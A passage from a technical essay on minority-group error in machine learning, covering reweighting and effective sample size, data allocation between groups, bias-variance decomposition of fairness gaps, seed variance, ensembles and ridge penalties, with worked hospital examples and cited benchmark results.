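$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

outcomes. This number is the effective sample size. It equals $n$ when all the weights are equal and falls towards 1 as a single example takes over.

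Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 patients, of whom 50 are women, and wants a model for a clinic where half the patients are women. Full reweighting gives each woman a weight of 10 and each man a weight of 0.526. The weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to 5,263, so the effective sample size is 190, which means the weighted records give the same precision as 190 equally weighted ones.

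More generally, let $p$ be the share of the total weight that goes to the minority, and let $n_{\min}$ and $n_{\text{maj}}$ be the sizes of the two groups. Then

$$\frac{1}{n_{\text{eff}}} = \frac{p^2}{n_{\min}} + \frac{(1-p)^2}{n_{\text{maj}}}.$$

At $p = 0.5$ the effective sample size cannot exceed four times the number of minority examples. Adding a million men would raise the hospital's effective sample size from 190 to just under 200. Subsampling, which discards men until 50 are left, gives the same balance but an effective sample size of only 100.

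### How far to reweight

If full reweighting has too much variance and no reweighting has too much bias, the best weights should lie in between. Holstege and colleagues work out where in a model simple enough to solve. The outcome depends on $d$ inputs with the same slopes in both groups, but the groups have different intercepts:

$$y = a_g + x^\top\beta + \varepsilon, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(\varepsilon) = \sigma^2.$$

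The inputs are independent, have mean 0 and variance 1, and follow the same distribution in both groups. At the hospital, women's outcomes would be higher than those of men with identical measurements by a constant amount. The fitted model has a single intercept and no input for sex. The minority's share is $p_{\text{tr}}$ in training and $p_{\text{te}}$ in use, and the analyst chooses its share of the weight, $p$.

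1. In large samples the fitted intercept averages $p\,a_1 + (1-p)\,a_0$, where group 1 is the minority. Write $\Delta = a_1 - a_0$ for the gap between the intercepts. Predictions are then off by $(1-p)\Delta$ for the minority and by $p\Delta$ for the majority. Averaging the squares over the test population gives
$$\mathcal{B}^2 = \Delta^2\left[(1-p)^2\,p_{\text{te}} + p^2\,(1-p_{\text{te}})\right].$$

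2. Each of the $d+1$ coefficients adds about $\sigma^2/n_{\text{eff}}$ to the expected squared error, so
$$\mathcal{V} = \frac{\sigma^2(d+1)}{n_{\text{eff}}}.$$

3. The bias term is smallest at $p = p_{\text{te}}$ and the variance term at $p = p_{\text{tr}}$. Their sum is smallest at
$$p^* = \frac{p_{\text{te}} + \eta\, p_{\text{tr}}}{1+\eta}, \qquad \eta = \frac{d+1}{n\,p_{\text{tr}}(1-p_{\text{tr}})}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}.$$

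The last formula is easier to read as $p^* = p_{\text{tr}} + (p_{\text{te}}-p_{\text{tr}})/(1+\eta)$. The analyst should move a fraction $1/(1+\eta)$ of the way from the training share to the test share. That fraction is smaller when the data are noisy, there are many coefficients, or the groups are nearly alike.

If the hospital uses 100 measurements, so that $d+1 = 101$, and the noise variance and intercept gap are both 1, then $\eta = 2.13$ and the best weights move about a third of the way, to $p^* = 0.19$. The excess loss below is the expected squared error minus the noise variance.

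| Women's share of the weight | Effective sample size | Excess loss, balanced clinic | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (no reweighting) | 1,000 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 0.19 | 696 | **0.49** | 0.79 | 0.18 |
| 0.35 | 340 | 0.57 | **0.71** | 0.42 |
| 0.50 (full reweighting) | 190 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

Full reweighting multiplies the variance by 5.26, from 0.10 to 0.53, and leaves the balanced clinic worse off than no reweighting. By the same formulas, full reweighting becomes better than no reweighting once the hospital has about 2,100 patients. With 10,000 patients, the best share is 0.42.

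(The formulas are approximations for large samples, and 50 women are too few for 101 coefficients. But the sample size and the noise variance enter only through $\sigma^2/n$, so 10,000 patients with a noise variance of 10 give the same losses, and with 500 women the approximation is much safer.)

Holstege and colleagues call $\mathcal{B}^2$ the bias, but part of it is not estimation error. It equals $[(p-p_{\text{te}})^2 + p_{\text{te}}(1-p_{\text{te}})]$ times the squared gap, and the second term is the error from giving both groups the same intercept. In the balanced clinic this error is 0.25, whatever the weights. Subtracting it leaves an estimation error of 0.53 with full reweighting, 0.30 with none and 0.24 with the best weights.

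### Weights for the minority's own loss

The optimum of 0.19 is for the clinic as a whole; for the women alone, the best share is 0.35. This follows from setting $p_{\text{te}} = 1$ in the formulas, which gives the women's own expected loss. Holstege and colleagues do not make this calculation, but it follows from their model. At a share of 0.35, the women's excess loss is 0.71, compared with 0.78 with full reweighting and 1.00 without reweighting.

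The two criteria differ only in how they count bias, because both sexes have the same distribution of inputs and therefore the same variance at any given $p$. Moving the intercept towards the women's reduces their error and increases the men's. A clinic that averages over both sexes counts the men's loss against the women's gain, while the women's criterion includes only the gain. Each optimum lies the same fraction of the way from 0.05 to its target, which is 0.5 for the clinic's average and 1 for the women's criterion.

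Full reweighting is worse than a share of 0.35 for both women and men. Between 0.35 and 0.5, the women lose more from the extra variance than they gain from a better intercept. This supports the broader argument about variance, since weights closer to equal lower variance and here help the worst-off group. But lowering variance doesn't always help that group. In the same table, cutting the women's share from 0.35 to 0.05 lowers the variance by two thirds but raises their loss by 40%.

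### Learned weights on three benchmarks

In practice nobody knows the intercept gap or the noise variance, so Holstege and colleagues learn the weights from data. They set aside part of the training data as a validation set, then alternate between fitting the model with the current group weights and adjusting those weights to reduce the validation loss. They reweight the validation set to match the test population or, for some methods, use the loss on its worst group.

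They tested this procedure on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI. For each dataset they trained a network in the usual way, then refitted only its last layer, which amounts to a logistic regression on the network's learned features. They penalised the coefficients, partly because weights have little effect on a deep network without enough regularisation. They compared standard and learned weights for full reweighting, subsampling, group DRO, deep feature reweighting and Just Train Twice. Deep feature reweighting averages several last layers, each fitted to a different balanced subsample, and Just Train Twice gives extra weight to examples that a first model got wrong.

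The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs.

| Method | Waterbirds, standard | Waterbirds, learned | CelebA, standard | CelebA, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reweighting | 82.6 | 85.4 | 85.7 | 87.0 |
| Subsampling | 81.9 | 85.5 | 87.6 | 83.3 |
| Deep feature reweighting | 82.3 | 84.0 | 81.0 | 81.2 |
| Group DRO | 84.3 | 88.5 | 85.3 | 89.7 |
| Just Train Twice | 79.3 | 84.9 | 79.2 | 75.6 |

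On MultiNLI, learned weights raised the worst-group accuracy of full reweighting from 72.1% to 76.1%, with smaller gains for subsampling and deep feature reweighting.

Both clear losses are on CelebA. For Just Train Twice, the search for weights failed even on the validation set, so the cause was the optimisation. For subsampling, the procedure chose weights to improve the average accuracy over the four groups. That average rose slightly, from 89.1% to 89.2%, but the worst group lost more than four percentage points. The same conflict can occur in the hospital model, because the best weights for a balanced population are not the best weights for its worst-performing group.

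If variance makes standard weights too extreme, learned weights should help most when data are scarce. The gains were generally larger on Waterbirds, by far the smallest of the three datasets. Holstege and colleagues also repeated the CelebA test of full reweighting on fractions of the data. The benefit peaked at about 10% of the original size and was smaller at 5%, probably because the validation set had become too small to choose weights reliably. On Waterbirds, accuracy also depended less on the strength of the penalty when the weights were learned, and the researchers suggest that better weights compensate for a badly chosen penalty. These results fit an explanation based on variance, but the experiments did not measure how much the fitted models varied between training sets.

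### A limit set by the minority's own examples

In the hospital model, an unlimited supply of men would reduce the women's lowest achievable excess loss only from 0.71 to 0.67, while doubling the number of women would reduce it to 0.53. That result holds for one family of weighted fits, so another method might get around the shortage by learning more from the majority. Chatterji, Haque and Hashimoto (2022), in *Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification*, prove a limit that applies to every method, though for a different kind of problem.

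The setting is a classifier that predicts one of two labels from a single number $x$ between 0 and 1, for a population with equal numbers from each group. The groups share the same $P(y \mid x)$ but differ in how common each $x$ is. The only other assumption is that the probability of a label differs between two inputs by at most the distance between them. If the groups have no inputs in common, the worst-case excess error of any method trained on $n_{\min}$ minority examples is at least of order $n_{\min}^{-1/3}$, however many majority examples there are.

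The cube root comes from a simple trade-off:

1. Divide the minority's range of inputs into $K$ intervals. In the worst case, the more common label in each interval leads by only about $1/K$, and which label leads changes unpredictably from one interval to the next.
2. Detecting a lead of $1/K$ takes about $K^2$ examples, but each interval contains only about $n_{\min}/K$.
3. When $K$ is about $n_{\min}^{1/3}$ these numbers are equal, and any method is close to guessing in many of the intervals. Each wrong guess costs about $1/K$, or $n_{\min}^{-1/3}$.

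Halving the error therefore takes eight times as many minority examples. Majority examples do not help because they lie in a different region of the input space, and the assumptions do not connect the labels in that region with the labels in the minority region.

When the groups do share inputs, majority examples become useful. Define the overlap $\tau$ as 0 when the groups have no inputs in common and 1 when their distributions are identical. The lower bound is then

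$$\frac{1}{200\,\big(n_{\min}(2-\tau) + n_{\text{maj}}\,\tau\big)^{1/3}}.$$

With 50 minority and 950 majority examples, the quantity in the large brackets is 100 with no overlap, 145 with an overlap of 0.05 and 550 with an overlap of 0.5. Subsampling to 50 examples from each group, then predicting the more common label in each interval, gives an error of order $n_{\min}^{-1/3}$ at any overlap. In the worst case, no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor unless the overlap is large compared with $n_{\min}/n_{\text{maj}}$, which is about 0.05 here. Chatterji and colleagues prove a similar bound for the case where the two groups are the two labels. That bound depends only on $n_{\min}$, regardless of overlap.

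These bounds describe how error shrinks as data grow, but give little information about its size. With 50 minority examples and no overlap, the guaranteed minimum is about a tenth of a percentage point. The bounds also describe worst cases, and many real problems have structure that the worst case excludes. In the hospital model, the slopes are the same for both sexes, so only the intercept needs reweighting. An analyst who knew this could estimate the 100 slopes from the unweighted data and then fit the intercept with full weights. The excess loss would be about 0.36 for both women and men, which is half the women's excess loss under the best single set of weights. If the slopes differed between the sexes, the unweighted estimates would mostly reflect the men's slopes. Chatterji and colleagues likewise conclude that a method has to use some structure in the shift to do better than subsampling.

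Benchmarks show both patterns. In earlier results that Chatterji and colleagues collected, subsampling comes close to or beats the best method on several datasets. On MultiNLI, however, its worst-group accuracy is 68.9%, against 78.0% for the best method, so the discarded sentences evidently contained something useful for the small groups.

To test this directly, Chatterji and colleagues used importance weights and early stopping to train neural networks to tell cats from dogs. They started with 2,500 cats and 500 dogs, and measured accuracy on equal numbers of each. Adding only dogs raised accuracy by about six percentage points, while adding only cats brought little or no gain and sometimes lowered accuracy. Adding both in the original 5:1 ratio was less than two points better than adding the dogs alone. The minority here is a whole class, so the result may not apply to groups such as blond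 men, who share a label with many majority examples.

### Dividing a budget between groups

If too few minority examples limit accuracy, the best time to act is before collecting the data. If the hospital had recruited 500 women and 500 men, a balanced fit would have needed no weights, and its effective sample size would have been 1,000 instead of 190. The excess loss at the balanced clinic would have been 0.35, lower than with any weighting of the original records in the table.

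Fallah and colleagues derive a rule for dividing a fixed number of examples between two groups that share a linear model. A planner puts weight $\omega$ on the risk of group 1 and $1-\omega$ on that of group 2. When the planner knows how each group's inputs are spread, the bound on the weighted excess risk has the form $a/n_1 + b/n_2$, where

$$a = \omega^2\sigma_1^2\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma_1\Sigma_\omega^{-1}), \qquad b = (1-\omega)^2\sigma_2^2\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma_2\Sigma_\omega^{-1}),$$

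and $\Sigma_\omega$ is the weighted average of the groups' second-moment matrices. One more example from group 1 lowers this sum by about $a/n_1^2$, and one more from group 2 by about $b/n_2^2$. At the best division these gains are equal, so

$$\frac{n_1}{n_2} = \sqrt{\frac{a}{b}} = \frac{\omega\,\sigma_1}{(1-\omega)\,\sigma_2}\sqrt{\frac{\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma_1\Sigma_\omega^{-1})}{\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma_2\Sigma_\omega^{-1})}}.$$

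A group should supply more examples if the planner gives it more weight, its outcomes are noisier or its inputs are more spread out. This rule resembles the one statistician Jerzy Neyman proposed for surveys in 1934, which makes the sample from each part of a population proportional to that part's size times the standard deviation of its answers.

If the groups have equal noise and equally spread inputs, the rule reduces to $n_1/n_2 = \omega/(1-\omega)$. A planner who counts every person equally gives a 5% minority a weight of 0.05 and should take 5% of the sample from it, which is what random sampling does. A planner who gives the two groups equal weight should take half the sample from each, or two thirds from the minority if its outcomes have twice the standard deviation of the majority's. A representative sample is therefore the right choice for average accuracy but can be a poor one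 for a planner who weights the groups equally.

The rule changes when the planner must also estimate how the inputs are spread. The extra term that this adds when the groups' true coefficients, $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, differ is proportional to

$$\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)\|\beta_1-\beta_2\|^2.$$

If the two input distributions have similar tails, this term is smallest when the two samples are the same size, whatever the planner's weights. It is mostly estimator variance in the sense used here, though Fallah and colleagues call it a bias, because it comes from errors in the estimated spread of the inputs that vary from one training set to the next.

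The more the groups differ, the further this moves the division. In an example with $\omega = 0.8$, both groups have equal noise and inputs of variance 1, and the unknown constants in the bounds are set to 1. With identical coefficients, group 1 should supply 80% of the sample. Its share falls to 76% if the squared distance between the coefficients equals the noise variance, and to 53% if the squared distance is a hundred times the noise variance. In simulations, Fallah and colleagues also found that the best share moved from the planner's weight towards one half as the groups grew further apart. When the planner knew the spread of the inputs, the best share was about 71%, close to the 73% that the rule predicted.

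The rule assumes that examples from both groups cost the same. It minimises a weighted average of the two groups' risks, so it does not necessarily minimise the larger one.

### Good mixtures that are not balanced

Equal group sizes are often expensive and sometimes impossible to obtain. In *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) examine whether equal sizes are needed. They model the label and a spurious feature as two sets of Gaussian inputs. For a given mixture of the four groups, they find the linear classifier with the highest accuracy on that mixture, then compute its accuracy on a balanced population. They repeat this for 117,649 mixtures, using 49 values for each of three mixture settings. The classifier for the balanced mixture reached 92.1% accuracy. A tenth of the mixtures gave at least 91.8%, and many of these were far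 from balanced.

The same formulas show which change in the mixture would raise accuracy fastest. This is often not a step towards balance, especially when nearly all the examples have the same label. Pan and colleagues tested the idea on variants of four datasets, including Waterbirds and CelebA, with three starting mixtures each. At every step they added the same number of examples, either following the formulas or moving the mixture towards balance. After 15 steps, following the formulas gave higher worst-group accuracy in all 12 comparisons, by 1.4 to 12.2 percentage points. On one Waterbirds variant, accuracy was 84.2% with the formulas and 79.7% with balancing. These gains are probably larger than a typical user would see, because Pan and colleagues picked starting mixtures for which their theory predicted a substantial difference.

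Their theory also assumes the classifier that unlimited data would produce, so it leaves out estimator variance. It can be used to rank mixtures by the compromise they lead to, but not to work out how many examples of a rare group are enough. When a rare group has only a few dozen examples, reducing this variance is a further reason to collect more.

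## How much of a minority group's error is variance

The third premise of the argument for regularisation is that much of a minority group's error is variance. This is hard to test, partly because researchers use "variance" to mean several different things.

### Three quantities called variance

Estimator variance, the change in the fitted model from one training set to another, has two parts. Let $\hat f(x)$ be the prediction for a person with inputs $x$, and let $X$ be the inputs of everyone in the training set. Then

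$$\operatorname{Var}\big(\hat f(x)\big) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_X\big[\operatorname{Var}(\hat f(x)\mid X)\big]}_{\text{label noise}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_X\big(\mathbb{E}[\hat f(x)\mid X]\big)}_{\text{choice of inputs}}.$$

The label-noise term is the variance that would remain if the same people always entered the sample and only their outcomes changed. When all of the doctor's patients took one unit, this term was the whole variance. The other term comes from changes in who enters the sample, and it can be positive even if the labels have no noise. For example, when the doctor fitted a straight line to a drug effect that equals the square of the dose, her slope depended on how many patients in her sample took three units.

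Loss variance is the spread of losses across people for a single fitted model. Suppose a classifier is right about all 990 people in the majority and wrong about all 10 in the minority. Its loss variance under 0-1 loss is $0.01 \times 0.99 = 0.0099$, but its estimator variance is zero if every training set produces this same classifier. Loss variance can also be zero when the fitted model changes between samples. If everyone takes one unit of a drug with a true slope of 1 and no noise, a fitted slope of either 0.5 or 1.5 gives every patient a squared loss of 0.25.

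Penalising the variance of the loss can raise estimator variance rather than lower it. The chi-squared robust risk of Hashimoto and colleagues is closely related to such a penalty. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the worst expected loss within a ball of radius $\rho$ is at most $\mathbb{E}[\ell] + \sqrt{\rho \operatorname{Var}(\ell)}$. Lowering this risk puts more weight on the people with the highest losses. The estimator's variance can then rise because, as with importance weights, the fit depends on fewer examples.

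### Splitting a gap into noise, bias and variance

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split each group's expected error into three parts and then compare the parts between groups. For a person with given inputs, the optimal prediction is the one with the lowest expected loss. The main prediction is what the training method typically predicts for that person: the average over training sets for squared error, or the majority vote for right-or-wrong predictions. Noise is the expected loss of the optimal prediction, bias is the loss of the main prediction measured against the optimal one, and variance is the average loss of individual predictions measured against the main one. For groups 0 and 1, the gap in expected error is

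$$\big|(\bar N_0 - \bar N_1) + (\bar B_0 - \bar B_1) + (\bar V_0 - \bar V_1)\big|.$$

This bias is broader than estimator bias because it is measured against the optimal prediction, which can use the person's group and need not come from the kind of model being fitted. It therefore includes the error from fitting one slope to two groups whose slopes differ.

Variance always adds to a group's squared error, but when predictions are scored only as right or wrong, it can also reduce the error. Suppose a patient has an 80% chance of a stroke, so the optimal prediction is "stroke", which is wrong 20% of the time. If 70% of training sets produce a model that predicts "stroke", the patient's expected error is $0.7 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times 0.8 = 0.38$. Removing the variance, so that every model gives the majority prediction, lowers the error to 0.20. But if only 30% of training sets produce a model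 that predicts "stroke", the expected error is 0.62, and removing the variance raises it to 0.80. Reducing variance therefore helps people for whom most models make the optimal prediction and harms people for whom most models don't, which would include a minority group that the typical model gets wrong.

Differences in bias, variance and noise call for different remedies. A difference in bias means that the model class fits one group better than the other, so a more flexible class may help. A difference in variance calls for more training examples, especially from the group with the higher variance. A difference in noise means that the inputs predict the outcome less well in one group, and only new inputs can reduce it. Chen and colleagues prove that if the noise differs, a model can equalise expected error only by using new information or by adding bias or variance. They also warn that ordinary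 regularisation may fail to narrow a gap, because it can increase the bias for one group.

### Learning curves and what they found

Variance is the easiest part to estimate. An analyst trains the model on many random subsamples or bootstrap samples, takes the main prediction for each person and measures how far the individual predictions depart from it. Bias and noise are harder to separate, because nobody knows the optimal prediction. A learning curve avoids this problem by showing how a group's error falls as the number of training examples grows. Chen and colleagues fit the curve

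$$\bar\gamma_a(n_a) = \alpha_a n_a^{-\beta_a} + \delta_a,$$

where $\delta_a$ is the error that would remain with unlimited data, made up of noise and permanent bias. The other term is the error that more data would remove. It includes variance, but also any bias that shrinks as the sample grows, so a falling curve is not proof of variance alone.

The estimate of $\delta_a$ can be sensitive to the exponent $\beta$. Suppose a group's error is 0.30 with 1,000 examples and 0.25 with 4,000. The error then levels off at 0.20 if $\beta = 0.5$, but at 0.13 if $\beta = 0.25$. Measuring the error at more sample sizes helps to choose between the two curves, but $\delta_a$ is always an extrapolation from the data.

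Chen and colleagues applied the method to three datasets, holding out at least 20% of the data for testing and averaging over 50 random splits. The results differed across datasets.

**Income.** A random forest, which combines many decision trees, predicted from census data whether each of 32,561 people earned more than \$50,000, without using gender as an input. The model missed 44.8% of high-earning women and 38.8% of high-earning men. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 training examples shrank the gap in missed high earners by 40%, but the fitted curves imply that a gap of about four percentage points would remain with unlimited data. Men had the higher overall error, and one estimate of the noise was 0.10 to 0.19 for men and 0.04 to 0.07 for women. Among managers and executives, the model missed 41.2% of high-earning women and 15.7% of high-earning men. Chen and colleagues suggest that the inputs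 may predict pay less well for female managers than for male managers, in which case more detailed job categories could help.

Chen and colleagues used logistic regression to predict hospital deaths from the clinical notes of 25,879 intensive care patients. Hispanic patients had the lowest error, although they made up only about 3% of the sample and white patients made up 71%. More data narrowed some gaps between ethnic groups. Among cancer patients, error rates ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups, and more data did not reliably reduce them, so Chen and colleagues recommend collecting new inputs such as laboratory results.

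**Book reviews.** A random forest predicted star ratings from the text of 13,244 book reviews, 18% of which were for books by women. The mean squared error was 0.358 for women's books and 0.224 for men's. The fitted curves level off at 0.0013 and 0.0011, which suggests that more data would close the gap almost completely. However, these limits imply that the text of a review predicts its rating to within a few hundredths of a star, which is hard to believe. In a separate test with a linear regression, Chen and colleagues added reviews of women's books while keeping the number of reviews of men's books fixed. The error for women's books fell far below the error for men's. Adding reviews reduces variance for women's books, but it also shifts the shared model towards them, so the fall does not measure variance alone.

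These results support collecting more data in some cases, but they don't show that variance generally explains most of a minority group's error. In the hospital data, one of the smallest groups had the lowest error.

### A gap that more data cannot close

The most serious objection to the third premise is that imbalance can harm a minority even with unlimited data, because the classifier with the best average accuracy favours the majority. Suppose 90% of a hospital's patients are men, and a blood test gives a high, middle or low result, each for a third of the men and a third of the women. The model uses the result but not the patient's sex, and it predicts disease when the chance of disease given that result, pooled across both sexes, is at least one half.

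| Test result | Chance of disease, men | Chance of disease, women | Pooled, 90% men | Pooled, 50% men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Middle | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| Low | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

In this example, disease is equally common in both sexes and there is no estimation error. When 90% of the population are men, the best classifier predicts disease only for a high result, and it finds 64% of the men who have the disease but only 43% of the women. In a balanced population, the best classifier would also predict disease for a middle result and would find 93% of the cases in each sex. The women's accuracy would rise from 60% to 73%, and the men's would fall from 80% to 73%.

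Ma, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance*, prove a general version for continuous inputs. They measure the gap in true positive rates, the share of actual positives that a classifier finds in each group. Let group A have a share $\alpha > 1/2$ of the population. For the best classifier on the pooled population,

$$\text{gap} \;\geq\; \frac{\kappa\, c_\Psi\, c'}{\bar\omega_A\,\bar\omega_B}\Big(\alpha - \tfrac12\Big),$$

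where $\bar\omega_A$ and $\bar\omega_B$ are the groups' shares of all positives. Apart from technical requirements, the theorem has four conditions:

- Just below the threshold for a positive prediction, a larger share for group B raises the log-odds of a positive label at a rate of at least $c' > 0$. Just above the threshold, it never lowers them.
- Group B's share of the positives just below the threshold exceeds its share of all positives by at least $\kappa$.
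- Enough positives lie close to the threshold, with a density of at least $c_\Psi$.
- In a balanced population, the true positive rate of group A is at least as high as that of group B.

If the constants stay away from zero as $\alpha$ changes, the gap grows at least in proportion to the imbalance. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and the blood test example does not meet all of them.

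The conditions also show when this mechanism disappears. Let $g_A(x)$ and $g_B(x)$ be the densities of the inputs in each group, and let $\eta_A(x)$ and $\eta_B(x)$ be the chances of a positive label. As the share of group B grows, the log-odds at $x$ change at a rate proportional to

$$g_A(x)\,g_B(x)\,\big(\eta_B(x) - \eta_A(x)\big).$$

This is zero if the groups have the same relation between input and outcome, or if the inputs reveal the group. These are also the only two cases in which a group shift is a pure covariate shift. The objection is therefore strong for a hospital model with a few inputs, none of which is sex, and weaker for a network whose input is a photograph that reveals the person's sex.

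A related effect does apply to photographs. Ma, Zhang and Zhang also study groups with different proportions of positives. Suppose half of the women in a dataset and a tenth of the men are blond, an odds ratio of 9. Adding blond men until the proportions match multiplies the odds of "blond" by 9 for any photograph that clearly shows a man. If his hair colour is hard to judge and the chance of "blond" was 20%, it rises to 69%. In the original population, "dark" is the more accurate answer for such photographs, but it is wrong for every blond man among them. More photographs sampled the same way would not change that.

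The same lower bound on the gap, minus a term for estimation error and for the model's failure to match the true probabilities, holds with high probability for a classifier trained on finite data. Ma, Zhang and Zhang ran a simulation with 6,000 training examples, 15 inputs and equal proportions of positives. As they cut the smaller group from 3,000 people to 60, the gap of an ordinary logistic regression generally widened, while its overall performance changed little. Estimation error must also have grown as the group shrank, and the simulation does not separate it from the population effect.

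### Changing only the random seed

Training the same model repeatedly gives more direct evidence of variance. The random seed is a number that determines the chance elements of training, such as a network's initial parameters and the order of the examples. Changing only the seed shows how much the model varies for a fixed training set. The total variance also includes variation between training sets, so it is at least as large as the variance between seeds, averaged over training sets.

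In *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to predict income from US census data. They measured fairness by how far the true and false positive rates differed between women and men. Across 50 runs with the same data order but different initial parameters, the fairness scores rose and fell together during training, with an average correlation of 0.94. With the same initial parameters but different data orders, the correlation was 0.04. Almost all the variation in fairness therefore came from the data order, while overall performance stayed fairly stable.

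Predictions were least stable for the smallest subgroup, high-earning women. The share of women in this group whose predicted label changed at least once late in training was almost twice that of any other subgroup. A prediction that changes between two labels must be wrong some of the time, so part of this subgroup's error is variance. The most recent training examples had the strongest influence. When Ganesh and colleagues took networks with different training histories and trained them further on the same sequence of examples, the networks' fairness scores converged within one pass through the data.

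They also found that dropout, a regulariser that randomly switches off parts of the network during training, weakened the link between data order and fairness. At a dropout rate of 30%, the correlation between runs with the same data order was 0.80. They took this to mean that regularisation can reduce the influence of data order. But dropout adds its own randomness, so a lower correlation does not show that fairness varied less.

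Large pretrained models also vary between runs. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) repeatedly adapted a speech model and tested it on 8,998 recordings from 6,048 speakers. The spread between training runs was 8.9 times the uncertainty from the choice of test recordings, but much of this variation was not specific to any group. One measure of the gap between accents correlated at 0.94 with the overall word error rate, and only 4% of its variance between seeds remained after adjusting for overall accuracy. When a seed makes the whole model worse, a fairness measure can worsen without any change in how the groups compare. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a language model and found that the variation between runs was about twice the usual error bar from the test sample.

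Other experiments change the training examples, which comes closer to measuring estimator variance. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) describes a large set of such experiments on standard fairness tasks. For some people, the predictions varied so much between models that the decision was effectively arbitrary. The proposed remedy is to combine many models and make no prediction when they disagree too much. Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, conclude that such arbitrariness is common enough to cast doubt on the practical value of standard accuracy and fairness scores.

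### Averaging several models

An ensemble combines the predictions of several models, usually by averaging them. It offers a simple test of the third premise, because averaging removes variance and leaves bias in place. If $M$ models share a training set and differ only in their seeds, the variance of their average prediction is

$$V_{\text{data}} + \frac{V_{\text{seed}}}{M},$$

where $V_{\text{seed}}$ is the variance between seeds and $V_{\text{data}}$ is the variance that comes from the training set. However many models the ensemble has, $V_{\text{data}}$ remains.

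*FAIR-Ensemble* (Ko, D'souza et al., 2023) trained 20 networks on the CelebA hair-colour task. Combining them in an ensemble raised overall accuracy from 92.0% to 94.0% and accuracy on blond men from 9.4% to 21.8%. The minority gained about six times as many percentage points as the whole population, so variance between seeds was part of its error. But the ensemble still misclassified 78% of blond men. The networks therefore shared most of their mistakes on this group, and those shared mistakes must come from bias or from the training set they had in common.

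Ko and colleagues found a similar pattern in CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 equally common classes. For one network design, an ensemble raised accuracy from 50.7% to 58.3% on the ten hardest classes and from 92.4% to 93.5% on the ten easiest. Individual networks disagreed more about the hard classes. Some of the larger gain may be regression to the mean, because the researchers chose the ten hardest classes by a single network's accuracy, and chance probably made some of them look harder than they were.

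Ensembles do not always narrow gaps between groups. *The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles* (Schweighofer, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) tested ensembles of ten networks on 15 combinations of task and group, using chest X-rays and photographs of faces. In one task, the networks judged whether a person was at least 40. The ensemble was 2.2 percentage points more accurate than its average member, but the gap in true positive rates between men and women grew by 1.7 points, because the ensemble correctly identified more of the men who were at least 40 but no more of the women. In some other tasks the gap shrank.

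These results are compatible, because the group that gains most is the one on which the individual models disagree most, which need not be the minority. Schweighofer and colleagues tested this explanation with two groups of inputs made from pictures of clothing. Each input in the first group showed the same picture twice, while each input in the second showed two different pictures of the same kind of garment. The networks could use either picture in the second group, so they disagreed more there. The ensemble raised overall accuracy from 89.4% to 92.4%, but widened the gap in true positive rates from 8.0 to 13.3 points in favour of the second group. That group had high variance because its inputs contained more information, not because it was small.

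The ensembles raised accuracy for both groups in all 15 combinations. They therefore improved worst-group accuracy even where they widened the gap between the two groups.

Averaging predictions requires running every model for each input, whereas weight averaging combines the parameters of several networks into a single network. Ko and colleagues cite 2022 work by Ramé and colleagues that links weight averaging's success on unfamiliar data to variance under covariate shift. This supports the idea that lower variance helps under covariate shift, but it is not evidence about minority groups specifically.

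### Mistaking a small test group for a gap

The test set adds a further source of error, which has nothing to do with how the model was trained. If a group has $m$ test examples and the model's true accuracy on it is $p$, the measured accuracy has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/m}$. For two groups, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_0(1-p_0)}{m_0} + \frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{m_1}}.$$

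Suppose a model gets 90% of 1,000 majority examples right and 82% of 50 minority examples. The standard error of the difference is 5.5 percentage points, almost all of it from the minority estimate. A 95% interval for the eight-point gap runs from about −3 to 19 points, so the true accuracies could well be equal. Chen and colleagues recommend a test of this kind, with more exact methods for small samples. In their income data, the rates of missed high earners for men and women differ by six points, with an interval of about −1 to 13 points if the errors for the two groups are independent.

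Reporting only the size of a gap makes the problem worse, because chance differences in either direction then count as gaps. If the true accuracy is 90% in both groups, test samples of 1,000 and 50 produce an average absolute gap of about 3.5 points. Worst-group accuracy has a similar flaw because it is the lowest of several noisy figures. With four groups of 50 test examples and a true accuracy of 80% in each, the lowest measured accuracy will average about 74%.

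If every model is tested on the same 50 people, training with more seeds gives a more precise estimate of the method's average accuracy on those 50, but they may still be unusually easy or hard. A larger test set measures one trained model precisely, but another seed might have produced a model that performs quite differently on the group. An analyst who wants to know whether a training method harms a small group therefore needs both repeated training and enough test examples from that group.

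## When a ridge penalty helps the minority and when it harms it

The fourth premise is that regularisation removes more variance than it adds bias. For a ridge penalty on orthogonal features, we can calculate when this holds for a minority group. The same penalty can halve or triple the group's error, depending on how strong the group's distinctive signal is relative to the noise.

### The error of one penalised coefficient

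Ridge regression picks the coefficients $w$ that minimise

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n (y_i - x_i^\top w)^2 + \lambda \|w\|^2.$$

If the features are orthogonal over the training set, each coefficient has a separate solution. Suppose a feature has true coefficient $\theta$ and mean square $s$ in the training data.

1. Setting the derivative to zero gives the least-squares estimate multiplied by $s/(s+\lambda)$.
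2. The least-squares estimate averages $\theta$, so the penalised estimate averages $\theta s/(s+\lambda)$. Its bias is $-\lambda\theta/(s+\lambda)$.
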